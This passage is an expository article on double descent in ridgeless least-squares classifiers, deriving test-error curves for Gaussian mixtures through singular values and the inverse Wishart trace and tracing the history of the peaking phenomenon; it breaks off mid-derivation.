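# Double descent in ridgeless least-squares classifiers, from linear models to attention layers

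## What is a ridgeless least-squares classifier?

A least-squares classifier sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of a score, which is a weighted sum of the input's features. The weights come from ordinary linear regression, with +1 and −1 as the target values for the two classes. "Ridgeless" means that the regression puts no penalty on large weights or, more exactly, that the weights are the limit of the penalized solution as the penalty shrinks to zero.

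The method is decades old. Interest in it revived around 2019 because of double descent, a pattern in which a model's error on new data falls as the model grows, climbs to a peak near the size at which the model can just fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. Experimenters have found the pattern in decision trees and in deep neural networks, including transformers. Mathematicians can calculate the curve for a linear fit, whereas the curve for a deep network has to come from experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, counts ridgeless regression among the cleanest solvable cases.

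### Scores, labels and the square loss

A training set consists of n examples, each pairing an input x, a list of d numbers, with a label y, which is +1 or −1. For example, x might hold d measurements of a patient, and y might indicate whether the patient is sick or healthy. The classifier has a weight vector w, also of d numbers, and its linear score for x is the inner product $w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$. Many versions add a constant to the score, but the best constant is zero if the two classes lie symmetrically about the origin, and the formulas are simpler without it.

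Training picks the w that makes the scores close to the labels, as measured by the square loss $(y - w\cdot x)^2$. *Analytic Study of Double Descent in Binary Classification* (Kini and Thrampoulidis, 2020) points out that this loss also equals $(1 - y\,w\cdot x)^2$, because y is always +1 or −1. An example with label +1 and score 3 is on the correct side by a wide margin, yet its loss is 4, the same as for a score of −1, which is wrong.

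The square loss grows when a score overshoots its target on the correct side, which is one reason to expect it to do badly at classification. Common advice favours the logistic or hinge loss, which do not grow in that case, but the square loss has done better in practice than this advice suggests. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2002 comparison by Rifkin in which regularised least squares performed about as well as the support vector machine, a standard classifier built on the hinge loss. It also cites experiments by Hui and Belkin in which modern neural networks did better with the square loss than with the usual cross-entropy loss on most classification tasks.

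The ridge penalty adds the squared length of w to the objective, with a strength λ > 0:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - w\cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2 .$$

Stack the inputs as the rows of a matrix X with n rows and d columns, and the labels in a vector y. Setting the gradient of the objective to zero gives the ridge solution, here in the form that Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, use:

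$$w_\lambda = (X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y .$$

The inverse always exists. No eigenvalue of $X^\top X$ is negative, and the term nλ lifts every one of them above zero.

### Taking the penalty to zero

With λ = 0 the formula breaks down whenever d exceeds n, because $X^\top X$ then has zero eigenvalues. The limit as λ shrinks towards zero is well behaved, though, and the singular value decomposition shows why. Any matrix X is a sum of terms $\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$, where the $u_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors with n entries, the $v_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors with d entries, and the singular values $\sigma_k$ are positive. In these terms

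$$w_\lambda = \sum_k \frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_k^2 + n\lambda}\,(u_k\cdot y)\,v_k .$$

As λ goes to zero, each fraction tends to $1/\sigma_k$. The sum includes only directions with $\sigma_k > 0$, so it stays finite. The limit is $X^+y$, where $X^+$ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, a matrix that inverts X where possible and gives zero elsewhere.

The form of the limit depends on whether n or d is larger. The formulas here assume that X has full rank, which holds with probability one for Gaussian inputs. If n is greater than d, then $X^+ = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$ and the limit is the ordinary least-squares solution, a unique best w that usually misses most of the labels by a little. If d is greater than n, then $X^+ = X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}$, so $Xw = XX^+y = y$. Every training example's score then equals its label and the loss is zero, which is what it means for a fit to interpolate the data.

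With more weights than examples, infinitely many other weight vectors also interpolate, because adding any vector u with $Xu = 0$ to w leaves the training scores unchanged. But w is a combination of the rows of X, and u is perpendicular to those rows. By Pythagoras, $\|w+u\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + \|u\|^2$, so every other interpolating vector is longer than w. The ridgeless limit is therefore the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest weight vector that fits the training set perfectly. The boundary between the two cases, n = d, is the interpolation threshold.

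Gradient descent on the square loss reaches this solution without a penalty or an explicit pseudoinverse. It repeats the step $w \leftarrow w + tX^\top(y - Xw)$. Hastie and colleagues give a short proof that the steps converge to $X^+y$ if w starts at 0 and the step size t is at most one over the largest eigenvalue of $X^\top X$. Each step adds a combination of the rows of X, so w stays in the space they span, which contains only one minimiser of the loss, the shortest. The limit depends on the starting point. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, state the general rule that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, ends at the minimiser closest to its starting point.

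### One, two and three points in the plane

We can check all of this by hand with two weights. If d = 2 and the only training example is x = (2, 1) with label +1, every w on the line $2w_1 + w_2 = 1$ fits it, including (0.5, 0) and (0, 1). With penalty λ, the ridge solution is $(2,1)/(5+\lambda)$. At λ = 1 that is (0.33, 0.17), which gives a score of 0.83, slightly below the label. As λ goes to zero, the solution approaches (0.4, 0.2), which scores exactly 1 and has length 0.45, the shortest of any point on the line. Gradient descent from the origin moves straight towards (0.4, 0.2), because every step is a multiple of (2, 1). Starting from (0, 1), it would not move, because the loss there is zero.

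Adding a second example, x = (1, 2) with label −1, gives the equations $2w_1 + w_2 = 1$ and $w_1 + 2w_2 = -1$, whose only solution is w = (1, −1). Its length is 1.41, about three times that of the shortest solution to the first equation alone. An extra equation can rule out solutions but never add any, so the shortest solution never gets shorter.

A third example, x = (1, −1) with label +1, overdetermines the problem. The weight vector (1, −1) gives it a score of 2 instead of 1, and no w fits all three labels. Ordinary least squares gives w = (0.67, −0.67), with scores of 0.67, −0.67 and 1.33. Each score misses its label by a third, all three signs are right, and the length of w drops back to 0.94. In this example the weight vector is longest exactly when the number of examples equals the number of weights, and that length contributes substantially to the error peak there.

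### Two kinds of error

Training error is the share of training examples that the classifier puts in the wrong class. It can be zero even when the square loss is not, because an output needs only the same sign as its label to be classified correctly, not the same value. In the three-point fit, for example, the training error is zero but the average square loss is 1/9.

The same distinction applies to new data. Test error is the probability that the classifier assigns the wrong class to a fresh example drawn from the same source as the training set. Squared test error is the average of $(y - w\cdot x)^2$ over fresh examples. Dividing all the weights by ten doesn't change the sign of any output, so test error stays the same. But if the outputs previously matched the labels of +1 and −1 exactly, they become +0.1 and −0.1, and squared test error rises from 0 to 0.81.

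Muthukumar and colleagues study a model in which a few favoured directions carry more variance than the rest and the number of features grows faster than the number of samples, n. They prove that, for some settings, the classification test error of minimum-norm interpolation of the ±1 labels approaches zero as n increases, while the squared error of the matching regression task stays high. Interpolation shrinks the true signal, which makes numerical predictions inaccurate but often leaves their sign correct. Results about squared error, which make up most of the early theory of double descent, therefore do not automatically apply to classifiers.

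### The sample ratio and the proportional limit

The main parameter is the sample ratio α = n/d, the number of training examples per weight. Interpolation is possible up to α = 1. Many papers use the inverse, the number of features divided by the number of samples. Hastie and colleagues call it γ, and Kini and Thrampoulidis call it κ, so κ = 2 corresponds to α = 1/2.

Classical statistics fixes d and lets n grow, which sends α to infinity and leaves out the region around α = 1. The proportional limit lets n and d grow together at a constant ratio. With a training set of modest size, the test error is partly random because w depends on the particular examples in the set. In the proportional limit, for data models like the Gaussian one, this randomness averages out and the test error converges to a fixed value for each α.

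Although real problems have finite n, such a limit describes them very well when the data are simple. Kini and Thrampoulidis simulated classifiers with n = 500, averaged over 300 random problems, and the results fell on the theoretical curves. In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025) also use the limit beyond linear models, for a classifier with an attention layer.

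### Two Gaussian clouds

To calculate a test error one has to say where the data come from. The standard choice is the two-class Gaussian mixture. Toss a fair coin for the label y, then set

$$x = y\mu + z ,$$

where μ is a fixed vector with d entries and z is noise, d independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The inputs form two round clouds, one centred at μ and the other at −μ. The signal strength s is the length of μ, or half the distance between the centres, in units of the noise's standard deviation.

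Even someone who knew μ would make mistakes, because the clouds overlap. The best possible rule assigns x to the nearer centre, which is given by the sign of $\mu\cdot x$, so the best classifier is linear with weights along μ. For an example with label y, the score $\mu\cdot x$ equals $ys^2$ plus a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation s. The sign is wrong when that variable pushes the score more than $s^2$ in the wrong direction. This has the same probability as a standard normal variable exceeding s, which is written Q(s). *The Interplay of Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Variance Misspecification in Gaussian Mixtures* (Serov, Balanov and Bendory, 2026) derives the same value in the form $\tfrac12\,\mathrm{erfc}(\|\mu\|/\sqrt2\sigma)$, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The minimum error is about 2.3% for s = 2, 16% for s = 1, and 46% for s = 0.1, which is barely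 better than guessing.

The error floor Q(s) does not depend on d, but d does affect how hard it is to learn. With d = 1,000 and s = 2, a typical noise vector has length about 32, so each training example is mostly noise, and the fit has to recover the direction of μ from n such examples. In the proportional limit, the gap between the ridgeless classifier's error and Q(s) depends only on s and α.

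### Double descent against samples and against dimension

There are two easily confused ways to draw the curve. The first holds the dimension fixed and adds training examples, which gives a learning curve, and its two-dip shape is called sample-wise double descent. The second holds the training set fixed and adds features, which gives a linear model more weights. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, calls this model-wise double descent, though "dimension-wise" works equally well for a linear classifier. According to the review, researchers first noticed the peak in learning curves of the pseudo-Fisher linear discriminant. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) identifies that method with minimum-norm linear regression, which makes it a ridgeless least-squares classifier.

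For the Gaussian mixture, the test error is near one half with very few samples. It falls as n grows, starts rising well before n reaches d, peaks at n = d, and then falls towards Q(s). The rise is surprising because more data makes the classifier worse. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) isolates this effect in a regression problem with d = 1,000 and a little label noise. Its formula gives a squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, of 0.19 with 900 samples and about 1.0 with 990.

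When error is plotted against the dimension d, α decreases from left to right because adding weights lowers it. The curve starts where n is much larger than d, peaks at d = n, and continues into the range where the classifier interpolates the training data. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) describes this curve for random features, where the error of the minimum-norm fit peaks when the number of features is close to the number of examples, then falls.

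Loog and colleagues remark that what matters intuitively is the sample size relative to the model's complexity. This is right for the position of the peak, which is at α = 1 in both plots. The rest of the curve can differ between them, because adding examples changes only α, while adding features changes α and may also change how much signal the inputs contain. In the regression model of Hastie and colleagues, which has independent features and a signal of fixed total strength, the error only rises with dimension while n exceeds d, so there is no first dip. In Kini and Thrampoulidis's model, each new feature adds some signal, and the dip appears. The peak results from the fitting method, but whether the error dips before it as dimension grows depends on how much signal the added features contribute.

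## Why does test error peak when the number of samples equals the dimension?

Double descent was observed thirty years before it was named. The review of the early literature by Loog and colleagues begins with a 1989 experiment on artificial data, in which classifiers trained by minimum-norm linear regression had learning curves with two descents. *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning* (Vallet, Cailton and Refregier, 1989), by the same group, describes a classifier that gets nearly all its training examples right but does poorly on new ones. It links this to the spread of the eigenvalues of the training inputs' covariance matrix, which is close to today's explanation.

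A year later Opper, Kinzel, Kleinz and Nehl studied the effect theoretically. They let the number of weights go to infinity at a fixed sample ratio α and proved, for particular settings, that the solution improves as soon as α moves away from 1. Through the 1990s Robert Duin and co-workers in Delft studied the same classifier as the pseudo-Fisher linear discriminant. Fisher's discriminant multiplies the difference between the two class means by the inverse of the covariance matrix. That inverse does not exist when d exceeds n, so the "pseudo" version uses the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse. Papers from this period call the effect "peaking". *The Shape of Learning Curves* warns against confusing it with an older meaning of the word, the finding that many classifiers do best with a moderate number of features.

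In 2000 Duin published the first feature curves on real data with the double-descent shape. Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal named the pattern in 2019, when they described it for modern high-complexity models, including two-layer neural networks and random forests. In a letter to the journal that published the 2019 paper, Loog and colleagues gave a history of the pattern to point out that earlier researchers had noticed it.

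### An experiment with 30 features

Skurichina and Duin (2002), in *Bagging, Boosting and the Random Subspace Method for Linear Classifiers*, tested the pseudo-Fisher discriminant, with a constant added to the score, on several data sets. One has two Gaussian classes of 500 vectors each, with 30 features and a shared covariance matrix. The class means differ by 3 in only two of the features, and the best possible rule has an error of 7.2%. They drew random training sets of increasing size, tested each classifier on the remaining vectors, and averaged the error over 50 repetitions. The error fell to a minimum, rose to a maximum at 30 training examples, which equals the number of features, and then fell again.

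Skurichina and Duin (1999), in *Regularisation of Linear Classifiers by Adding Redundant Features*, showed that adding redundant features lowers the error when n is close to d. Adding more data can raise the error of this classifier. Both effects follow from the singular values of the data matrix.

### Small singular values magnify the noise in the labels

In terms of singular vectors, the ridgeless solution is

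$$w = \sum_k \frac{u_k\cdot y}{\sigma_k}\,v_k .$$

Let β be the best linear predictor, the weight vector that least squares would reach with unlimited data, and let η be the part of the labels that it misses, so that $y = X\beta + \eta$. The signal $X\beta$ contributes $\sigma_k (v_k\cdot\beta)$ to the inner product $u_k\cdot y$. Dividing by $\sigma_k$ cancels this factor, so the signal part of w is the projection of β onto the space that the training inputs span, which is never longer than β. The noise η has no factor of $\sigma_k$ to cancel, so its contribution to w along $v_k$ is $(u_k\cdot\eta)/\sigma_k$, which is huge when $\sigma_k$ is tiny.

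There is noise in this sense even when every label is correct. For the two Gaussian clouds with means ±μ and signal strength s, the best linear predictor is $\beta = \mu/(1+s^2)$. Its score for an input with label y is $y s^2/(1+s^2)$ plus a random term. The residual η, which is the label minus the score, has variance $1/(1+s^2)$, or 0.5 at s = 1 and 0.2 at s = 2. A linear score cannot equal +1 and −1 exactly on overlapping clouds, and least squares treats this misfit the same way as label errors. In the d − 1 directions perpendicular to μ, the inputs are pure noise and independent of η, so the theory of regression with noisy labels applies.

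In a model with two weights, adding a second training example can make the fit much worse. Suppose only the first feature carries information about the class, with means at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and unit noise in both features. The first training example is (1, 0) with label +1. The minimum-norm fit is w = (1, 0), which is the ideal direction, and its test error is Q(1), or 16%. The second example is (1, 0.1) with label −1, an unlucky draw from the other class. The equations are now $w_1 = 1$ and $w_1 + 0.1w_2 = -1$, and their only solution is w = (1, −20).

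The two inputs are nearly collinear, so the data matrix has singular values of about 1.42 and 0.07. The smaller one corresponds to the difference between the two examples, which have opposite labels. Fitting those labels requires dividing by 0.07, which produces the weight of −20. The classifier then depends almost entirely on the uninformative feature, and its test error is 48%. If the second label had been +1, the solution would have stayed at (1, 0), because the labels would have had no component along the direction with the small singular value. A third example with a second coordinate of 1 would also rule out a weight of −20, since its score would be about 20 away from either label.

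### Why a square Gaussian matrix is close to singular

In high dimension, this happens even without unlucky inputs. In d dimensions, d − 1 Gaussian examples span every direction except one. If we add another example, its coordinate along that last direction is a standard normal g, usually smaller than 1 in size, while its total length is about $\sqrt d$. The new input therefore lies almost entirely in the span of the others, like the second point in the plane.

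Subtracting from the new row its projection onto the span of the earlier rows leaves a vector of length $|g|$. This vector is a linear combination of all the rows with coefficient 1 on the new row, so its coefficient vector has length at least 1. The smallest singular value is at most $|g|$ divided by the length of the coefficient vector, so $\sigma_{\min} \le |g|$. The true value is smaller still, on the order of $1/\sqrt d$, because the earlier rows were already close to linearly dependent.

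The nonzero singular values stay well above zero when n is far from d. With far fewer examples than dimensions, Gaussian rows are nearly perpendicular and every singular value is close to $\sqrt d$. With far more examples than dimensions, the columns are nearly perpendicular and every singular value is close to $\sqrt n$. Between these extremes, random matrix theory shows that for large n and d, the nonzero singular values fill the interval from $|\sqrt n - \sqrt d|$ to $\sqrt n + \sqrt d$, whose lower end is zero only at n = d.

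Krogh and Hertz, in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, used this spectrum to study how a linear unit learns from the outputs of a "teacher" with fixed weights. In their scaling, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is $(1-\sqrt\alpha)^2$ and the training time is its reciprocal, so gradient descent slows down without limit as α approaches 1 from either side. When they added noise to the weight updates but kept the labels exact, the error diverged as α decreased to 1. The source of the noise matters little here, since the same small eigenvalues amplify any noise.

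### Adding up the noise: the inverse Wishart trace

If the noise entries are independent with variance $\tau^2$, the average squared length of the noise part of w is $\tau^2$ times the expected sum of the $1/\sigma_k^2$. For n > d, that sum is the trace of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$. When X has independent standard normal entries, $X^\top X$ is a Wishart matrix, and the expected trace of its inverse has an exact formula.

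Let $r_j$ be the part of column j of X perpendicular to the other d − 1 columns. Row j of the pseudoinverse lies in the span of the columns and has inner product 1 with column j and 0 with every other column. The only such vector is $r_j/\|r_j\|^2$. Its squared length, $1/\|r_j\|^2$, is the j-th diagonal entry of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$.

Column j holds n independent standard normal numbers, and the other columns take up d − 1 of its n dimensions. So $\|r_j\|^2$ is a sum of $k = n-d+1$ squared standard normal variables, a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom. The average of the reciprocal of such a variable is $1/(k-2)$ for k > 2, by direct integration of the density. Each diagonal entry therefore averages $1/(n-d-1)$, and there are d of them:

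$$\mathbb E\,\mathrm{tr}\,(X^\top X)^{-1} = \frac{d}{n-d-1}\qquad (n \ge d+2).$$

For $d > n$, the roles of rows and columns swap. The same argument, applied to the $n$ rows of $XX^\top$, gives $n/(d-n-1)$ for $d \ge n+2$. In the proportional limit, the two expressions become $1/(\alpha-1)$ above the threshold and $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ below it.

| Samples n (d = 1,000) | Sample ratio α | Smallest singular value, approx. | Expected sum of 1/σ² |
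|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 9.3 | 1.0 |
| 900 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 9.1 |
| 990 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 110 |
| 1,010 | 1.01 | 0.16 | 111 |
| 1,100 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 10.1 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 13 | 1.0 |

The expected test error is infinite at n = d − 1, d and d + 1. Each training set gives a finite w, but the norm of w is very large often enough that the average test error over simulated runs never converges.

The formula also explains the effect of the useless features. With n = d = 1,000, the expected sum is infinite. Adding 100 noise columns raises d to 1,100 and lowers the expected sum to 1,000/99, or about 10. With the extra columns, many weight vectors match the labels, and the shortest is far shorter than the only solution at d = 1,000.

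### Isolating the inverse

A calculation for Gaussian data shows that small singular values are sufficient for a peak. In *The Peaking Phenomenon in Semi-supervised Learning*, Krijthe and Loog (2016) used simulations to test whether they cause it. Above the threshold, the solution is a product of two estimates, $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ and $X^\top y$. Only the second needs labels, so the two can be improved separately. Adding two unlabelled examples, which affects only the inverse, typically raised the error when n was below d. Labelling those two examples always lowered it. The two effects together matched the change from adding two labelled examples at once.

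They then added two examples but kept the rank of the matrix the same by discarding its weakest new directions before inverting it. This time the error tended to fall. The extra information was useful, and the harm came from the new directions, whose variance the data determine least precisely.

Raudys and Duin derived a similar decomposition in 1998, using an approximate error formula with three parts. Two parts, the quality of the estimated class means and the number of dimensions in use, improve with every sample. The third, the quality of the estimated eigenvalues, gets worse as n approaches d from below. Krijthe and Loog caution that this formula describes a slightly different discriminant, which coincides with least squares only for n > d. For n < d, the formula explains the shape of the least-squares error curve but doesn't predict its values.

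The nearest mean classifier, which assigns an input to the closer of the two class averages, is a good control because it doesn't invert a covariance matrix. The *trunks example* on the pattern-recognition website 37steps compares it with Fisher's discriminant on Gaussian data with independent features, where each feature carries less class information than the one before. With 25 training examples per class, the error of Fisher's discriminant peaks sharply at exactly 50 features. The nearest mean classifier has no such peak and has lower error at every number of features. The comparison favours the nearest mean classifier, because the data has no correlations or unequal variances for an estimated covariance matrix to correct.

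### Why test error stops at one half

Squared test error has no ceiling. For the two Gaussian clouds it is

$$(1 - w\cdot\mu)^2 + \|w\|^2 ,$$

and the second term grows with the noise. The test error is $Q(w\cdot\mu/\|w\|)$, which depends only on the direction of w. Near the threshold the orthogonal noise, the part of w perpendicular to μ, makes the denominator grow while the numerator hardly changes. The ratio tends to zero and the test error to Q(0), which is one half.

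The classifier does worse than a coin toss only if w points away from μ. The noise spreads over all d directions, so only about 1/d of its squared length falls along μ, which is too little to reverse the signal except extremely close to the threshold. When noise dominates w, w is almost perpendicular to μ, so the predictions barely depend on the class.

With s = 2, d = 1,000 and 990 samples, the signal part of w has a squared length of 0.16 and the noise part about 20. The squared test error is about 20, whereas a classifier that scored every input zero would have a squared test error of 1. Yet the ridgeless classifier still does better than chance, misclassifying roughly 43% of new examples. For n > d, the approximation that Krijthe and Loog quote has the same structure. The argument of Q is s divided by the square root of the product of two factors, one of which is $1 + d/(n-d)$. With 1,010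 samples that factor is 101, which shrinks the effective signal about tenfold.

### When more data hurt

The same competition between signal and noise fixes where a learning curve turns upward. In the regression problem that Nakkiran analyses, the inputs are standard Gaussian, the true weight vector has length 1, and the labels carry noise with standard deviation σ. For α < 1 the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable $\sigma^2$ is approximately

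$$(1-\alpha) + \sigma^2\,\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

The first term is the signal that the fit misses. With n samples, the fit recovers the true weights only in the n directions that the inputs span and sets the weights in all other directions to zero, so each further sample recovers another 1/d of the signal. The second term is the noise variance times the inverse Wishart trace, and it increases with each further sample. The sum is smallest at $\alpha = 1-\sigma$, where its derivative is zero.

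With Nakkiran's d = 1,000 and σ = 0.1, the average error is lowest at 900 samples, and each additional sample raises it until n = 1,000. Above that threshold no signal is lost, and the error is $\sigma^2/(\alpha-1)$, which falls back to the 900-sample value of 0.19 only at about 1,053 samples. Someone with 1,050 samples would therefore get a lower average error by discarding 150 of them. When the noise is as strong as the signal, at σ = 1, the error rises from the first sample until n = d.

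Conventional accounts of the bias–variance tradeoff vary the model size. Here the model is fixed, and adding samples lowers the bias but raises the variance, which classical theory for n > d never predicts in this setting. These results describe averages over training sets. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) derives how the error of a finite training set fluctuates about its average. Under its assumptions, one can compare confidence intervals for the error at two sample sizes and confirm that the larger sample gives higher error.

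### A lower bound for any features

One might hope that Gaussian inputs are a bad case and that better features would avoid the peak. Holzmüller (2020), in *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression*, proved that they cannot when the labels are noisy. The theorem has mild conditions. The features have finite second moments, no feature is a linear combination of the others, the data matrix has full rank with probability one, and the label has variance at least $\sigma^2$ at every input. Then the part of the squared error that comes from label noise is at least

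$$\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{d+1-n}\ \ (d\ge n),\qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n+1-d}\ \ (d\le n).$$

Both expressions equal $\sigma^2 d$ at n = d. They hold for every finite n and d, and the features need not be independent of each other. Holzmüller verifies the conditions for polynomial features, random Fourier features and random deep networks with smooth activations such as tanh and GELU.

The geometry of the trace calculation makes the first bound plausible. When d > n, rescaling the features so that every direction has the same average strength can only lower the noise term. After rescaling, the expected squared distance from one example to the span of the other n − 1 is exactly d − n + 1 for any distribution. The average of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the average, so summing the reciprocals of these squared distances over the n examples gives an expected value of at least $n/(d+1-n)$.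 The Gaussian value, $n/(d-n-1)$, differs from this bound only by 2 in the denominator. Gaussian features are therefore close to optimal, at least in their sensitivity to label noise.

The bound applies to classifiers whose labels meet its noise condition. Two Gaussian clouds with correct labels do not, because far from the boundary the class is almost certain and the label variance is almost zero. Flipping each label with probability 5% raises the variance to at least 0.19 everywhere, which satisfies the condition. With n = d = 1,000, the squared test error then exceeds 190 for any features that satisfy the other conditions. The theorem does not directly bound the classification error, which depends on the signs of the predictions.

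### Peaks in other places, and no peak at all

The peak at n = d comes from forcing the scores to equal the labels, which other training rules do not require. A linear support vector machine needs each training example to be on the correct side by a margin, and it does not penalize scores beyond that margin. In Duin's experiments, its error fell steadily as samples were added. Opper and co-workers calculated the same result for the closely related perceptron of optimal stability. Other margin-based losses do produce a peak, but not where this theory places it. According to *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Spigler and colleagues found one for the squared hinge loss, typically at an n larger than d.

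The peak can also move because its location doesn't depend only on d. A learner that builds nonlinear features from its inputs may have a peak where n equals the input dimension, where n equals the number of trained weights, or at both, depending on how nonlinear it is. Features with unequal variances can add peaks below n = d.

Some learning curves rise at sample sizes far above the interpolation threshold, where small singular values are not the cause. The review describes "dipping" problems, in which a linear classifier gets worse with more data and never recovers. Dipping requires a task that no linear rule fits well and a training loss that differs from the error rate. The line with the lowest expected loss then classifies poorly, and a small training set sometimes gives a better line by chance.

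Loog, Viering and Mey showed in 2019 that the squared test error of least squares can also rise temporarily at sample sizes unrelated to the model's capacity. An example with a single weight, where the threshold is at n = 1, shows how. Let every label be +1, and let the input be 0.1 almost always and 1 once in 10,000 draws. A training set of only common inputs gives w = 10, which gives common inputs the correct score of 1 and the rare input a score of 10. With one sample, the average squared test error is 0.0082. With 100 samples, there is a 1% chance that the training set includes one rare input, which lowers w to 5.5 and the score of every common input to 0.55. The average error is then 0.0101, about a quarter higher. Beyond roughly 100 samples, the common inputs outweigh the occasional rare one, and the error falls to 0.0080 in the limit. Every score in this example is positive, so the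 classification error is zero at every sample size and only the squared test error peaks.

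## What is the exact test error for two balanced Gaussian classes?

The inverse-Wishart trace gives the size of the noise in the fitted weights. The test error also depends on how much of the weight vector points along the true signal. For two Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, with signal strength s, Kini and Thrampoulidis found both quantities in the proportional limit. The test error converges to

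$$Q\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}\right),\qquad \rho^2=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1+s^2}{s^2(\alpha-1)} & \text{for } \alpha>1,\\[2ex] \dfrac{1+\alpha^2s^2}{s^2\,\alpha(1-\alpha)} & \text{for } \alpha<1.\end{cases}$$

Here ρ is the length of the orthogonal noise divided by the length of the part of w that lies along μ. If ρ were zero, the error would be Q(s), the lowest possible. At α = 1, both expressions for ρ² are infinite and the error is one half at any signal strength.

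Kini and Thrampoulidis proved this with the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which replaces an optimisation over a large random matrix with a simpler one that involves only random vectors. The theorem also covers losses without an explicit solution, such as the logistic loss. For the square loss, they note that random matrix theory would work too, because the pseudoinverse gives the weights directly. The derivation below uses random matrix theory and needs only the trace formula and some calculus.

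### Two clouds become one

Let $a_i = y_i x_i$ be each training input multiplied by its label. Since $x_i = y_i\mu + z_i$ and $y_i^2 = 1$, this gives $a_i = \mu + y_i z_i$. Flipping the sign of a standard normal vector does not change its distribution, so the $a_i$ are n draws from a single Gaussian centred at μ. The loss on an example, $(y_i - w\cdot x_i)^2$, equals $(1 - w\cdot a_i)^2$. Training therefore fits the score $w\cdot a_i$ to 1 for every point.

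Now let $e = \mu/s$ be the unit vector along the signal and split the weights into $w = m\,e + v$, where the number m is the signal part and v, perpendicular to e, is the orthogonal noise. Split each point the same way. Its coordinate along e is $s + h_i$, with $h_i$ a standard normal number, and its remaining d − 1 coordinates form a standard normal vector $b_i$. The score is then

$$w\cdot a_i = m(s+h_i) + v\cdot b_i .$$

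In these terms, the test error $Q(w\cdot\mu/\|w\|)$ equals $Q(ms/\sqrt{m^2+\|v\|^2})$. Dividing the numerator and denominator by $m$ gives the formula above, with $\rho = \|v\|/m$. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (Wang and Thrampoulidis, 2020) gives the corresponding identity for any linear classifier and any noise covariance. We still need to find $m$ and $\|v\|$.

### What the signal direction cannot fit

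For a given m, the orthogonal part has to supply whatever the signal part leaves over, which for example i is

$$t_i = 1 - m(s+h_i).$$

With many examples, the average of $t_i^2$ approaches

$$T(m) = (1-ms)^2 + m^2 .$$

The first term is the squared gap between the average score and 1, and the second is the variance of the scores. No choice of m makes both zero. With s = 2, m = 0.5 gives an average score of 1 but leaves a variance of 0.25, while m = 0 removes the variance but makes every score zero. The sum of the two terms is smallest at $m = s/(1+s^2)$, which is 0.4 for s = 2. The minimum is $1/(1+s^2)$, the residual variance of the best linear predictor.

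Since $t_i$ depends only on $h_i$, which is independent of $b_i$, the leftovers affect v like label noise with variance T(m), even though every label is correct.

### Above the threshold

Stack the $b_i$ as the rows of a matrix B with n rows and d − 1 columns. As v varies, the vector $Bv$ ranges over a subspace of dimension d − 1 inside the n-dimensional space of score vectors. B has independent standard normal entries, so rotating that n-dimensional space does not change its distribution, and the subspace has a uniformly random orientation with no relation to the vector t of leftovers. The best v therefore removes a fraction of about $d/n = 1/\alpha$ of the squared length of t. The training loss that remains, per example, is

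$$\left(1-\frac1\alpha\right)T(m).$$

This holds for all m at once, because t is always a combination of the same two vectors, the vector of ones and the vector of the $h_i$. The factor in front does not involve m, so least squares picks the m that minimises T(m), namely $m = s/(1+s^2)$. The leftover has variance $1/(1+s^2)$, and the trace formula multiplies it by $1/(\alpha-1)$:

$$\|v\|^2 = \frac{1}{1+s^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\alpha-1}.$$

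Dividing by $m^2 = s^2/(1+s^2)^2$ gives the upper branch of ρ². Only the factor $1/(\alpha-1)$ depends on the sample size. Above the threshold, the signal part m does not change with the sample size, so extra samples improve the classifier only by shrinking v.

### Below the threshold

With fewer examples than weights, v can supply any leftover exactly. Every m then belongs to some weight vector with zero training loss, and the loss no longer decides between them. The ridgeless limit decides by length. For a given m, the shortest v that fits t has squared length $T(m)\,\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, again by the trace formula, so the minimum-norm interpolator minimises

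$$m^2 + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\left[(1-ms)^2+m^2\right].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$m = \frac{\alpha s}{1+\alpha s^2},\qquad \|v\|^2 = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{1+\alpha^2s^2}{(1+\alpha s^2)^2},$$

and the ratio of $\|v\|^2$ to $m^2$ is the lower branch.

Fitting the leftover requires a v whose squared length is $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the leftover. When α is small, there are far more dimensions than examples, so a short v can fit the labels by chance. The shortest interpolator therefore relies on v and keeps m small, roughly αs. As α approaches 1 from below, the factor becomes very large, and m approaches the value that minimizes the leftover, $s/(1+s^2)$, which is also its value above the threshold. The signal part is therefore continuous at α = 1, while the noise diverges on both sides.

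In the numerator $1+\alpha^2s^2$, the 1 comes from the shortfall of the average score and the $\alpha^2s^2$ comes from the spread. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the $1+s^2$ of the upper branch.

### Two separate costs

Adding 1 to each branch and simplifying gives a product:

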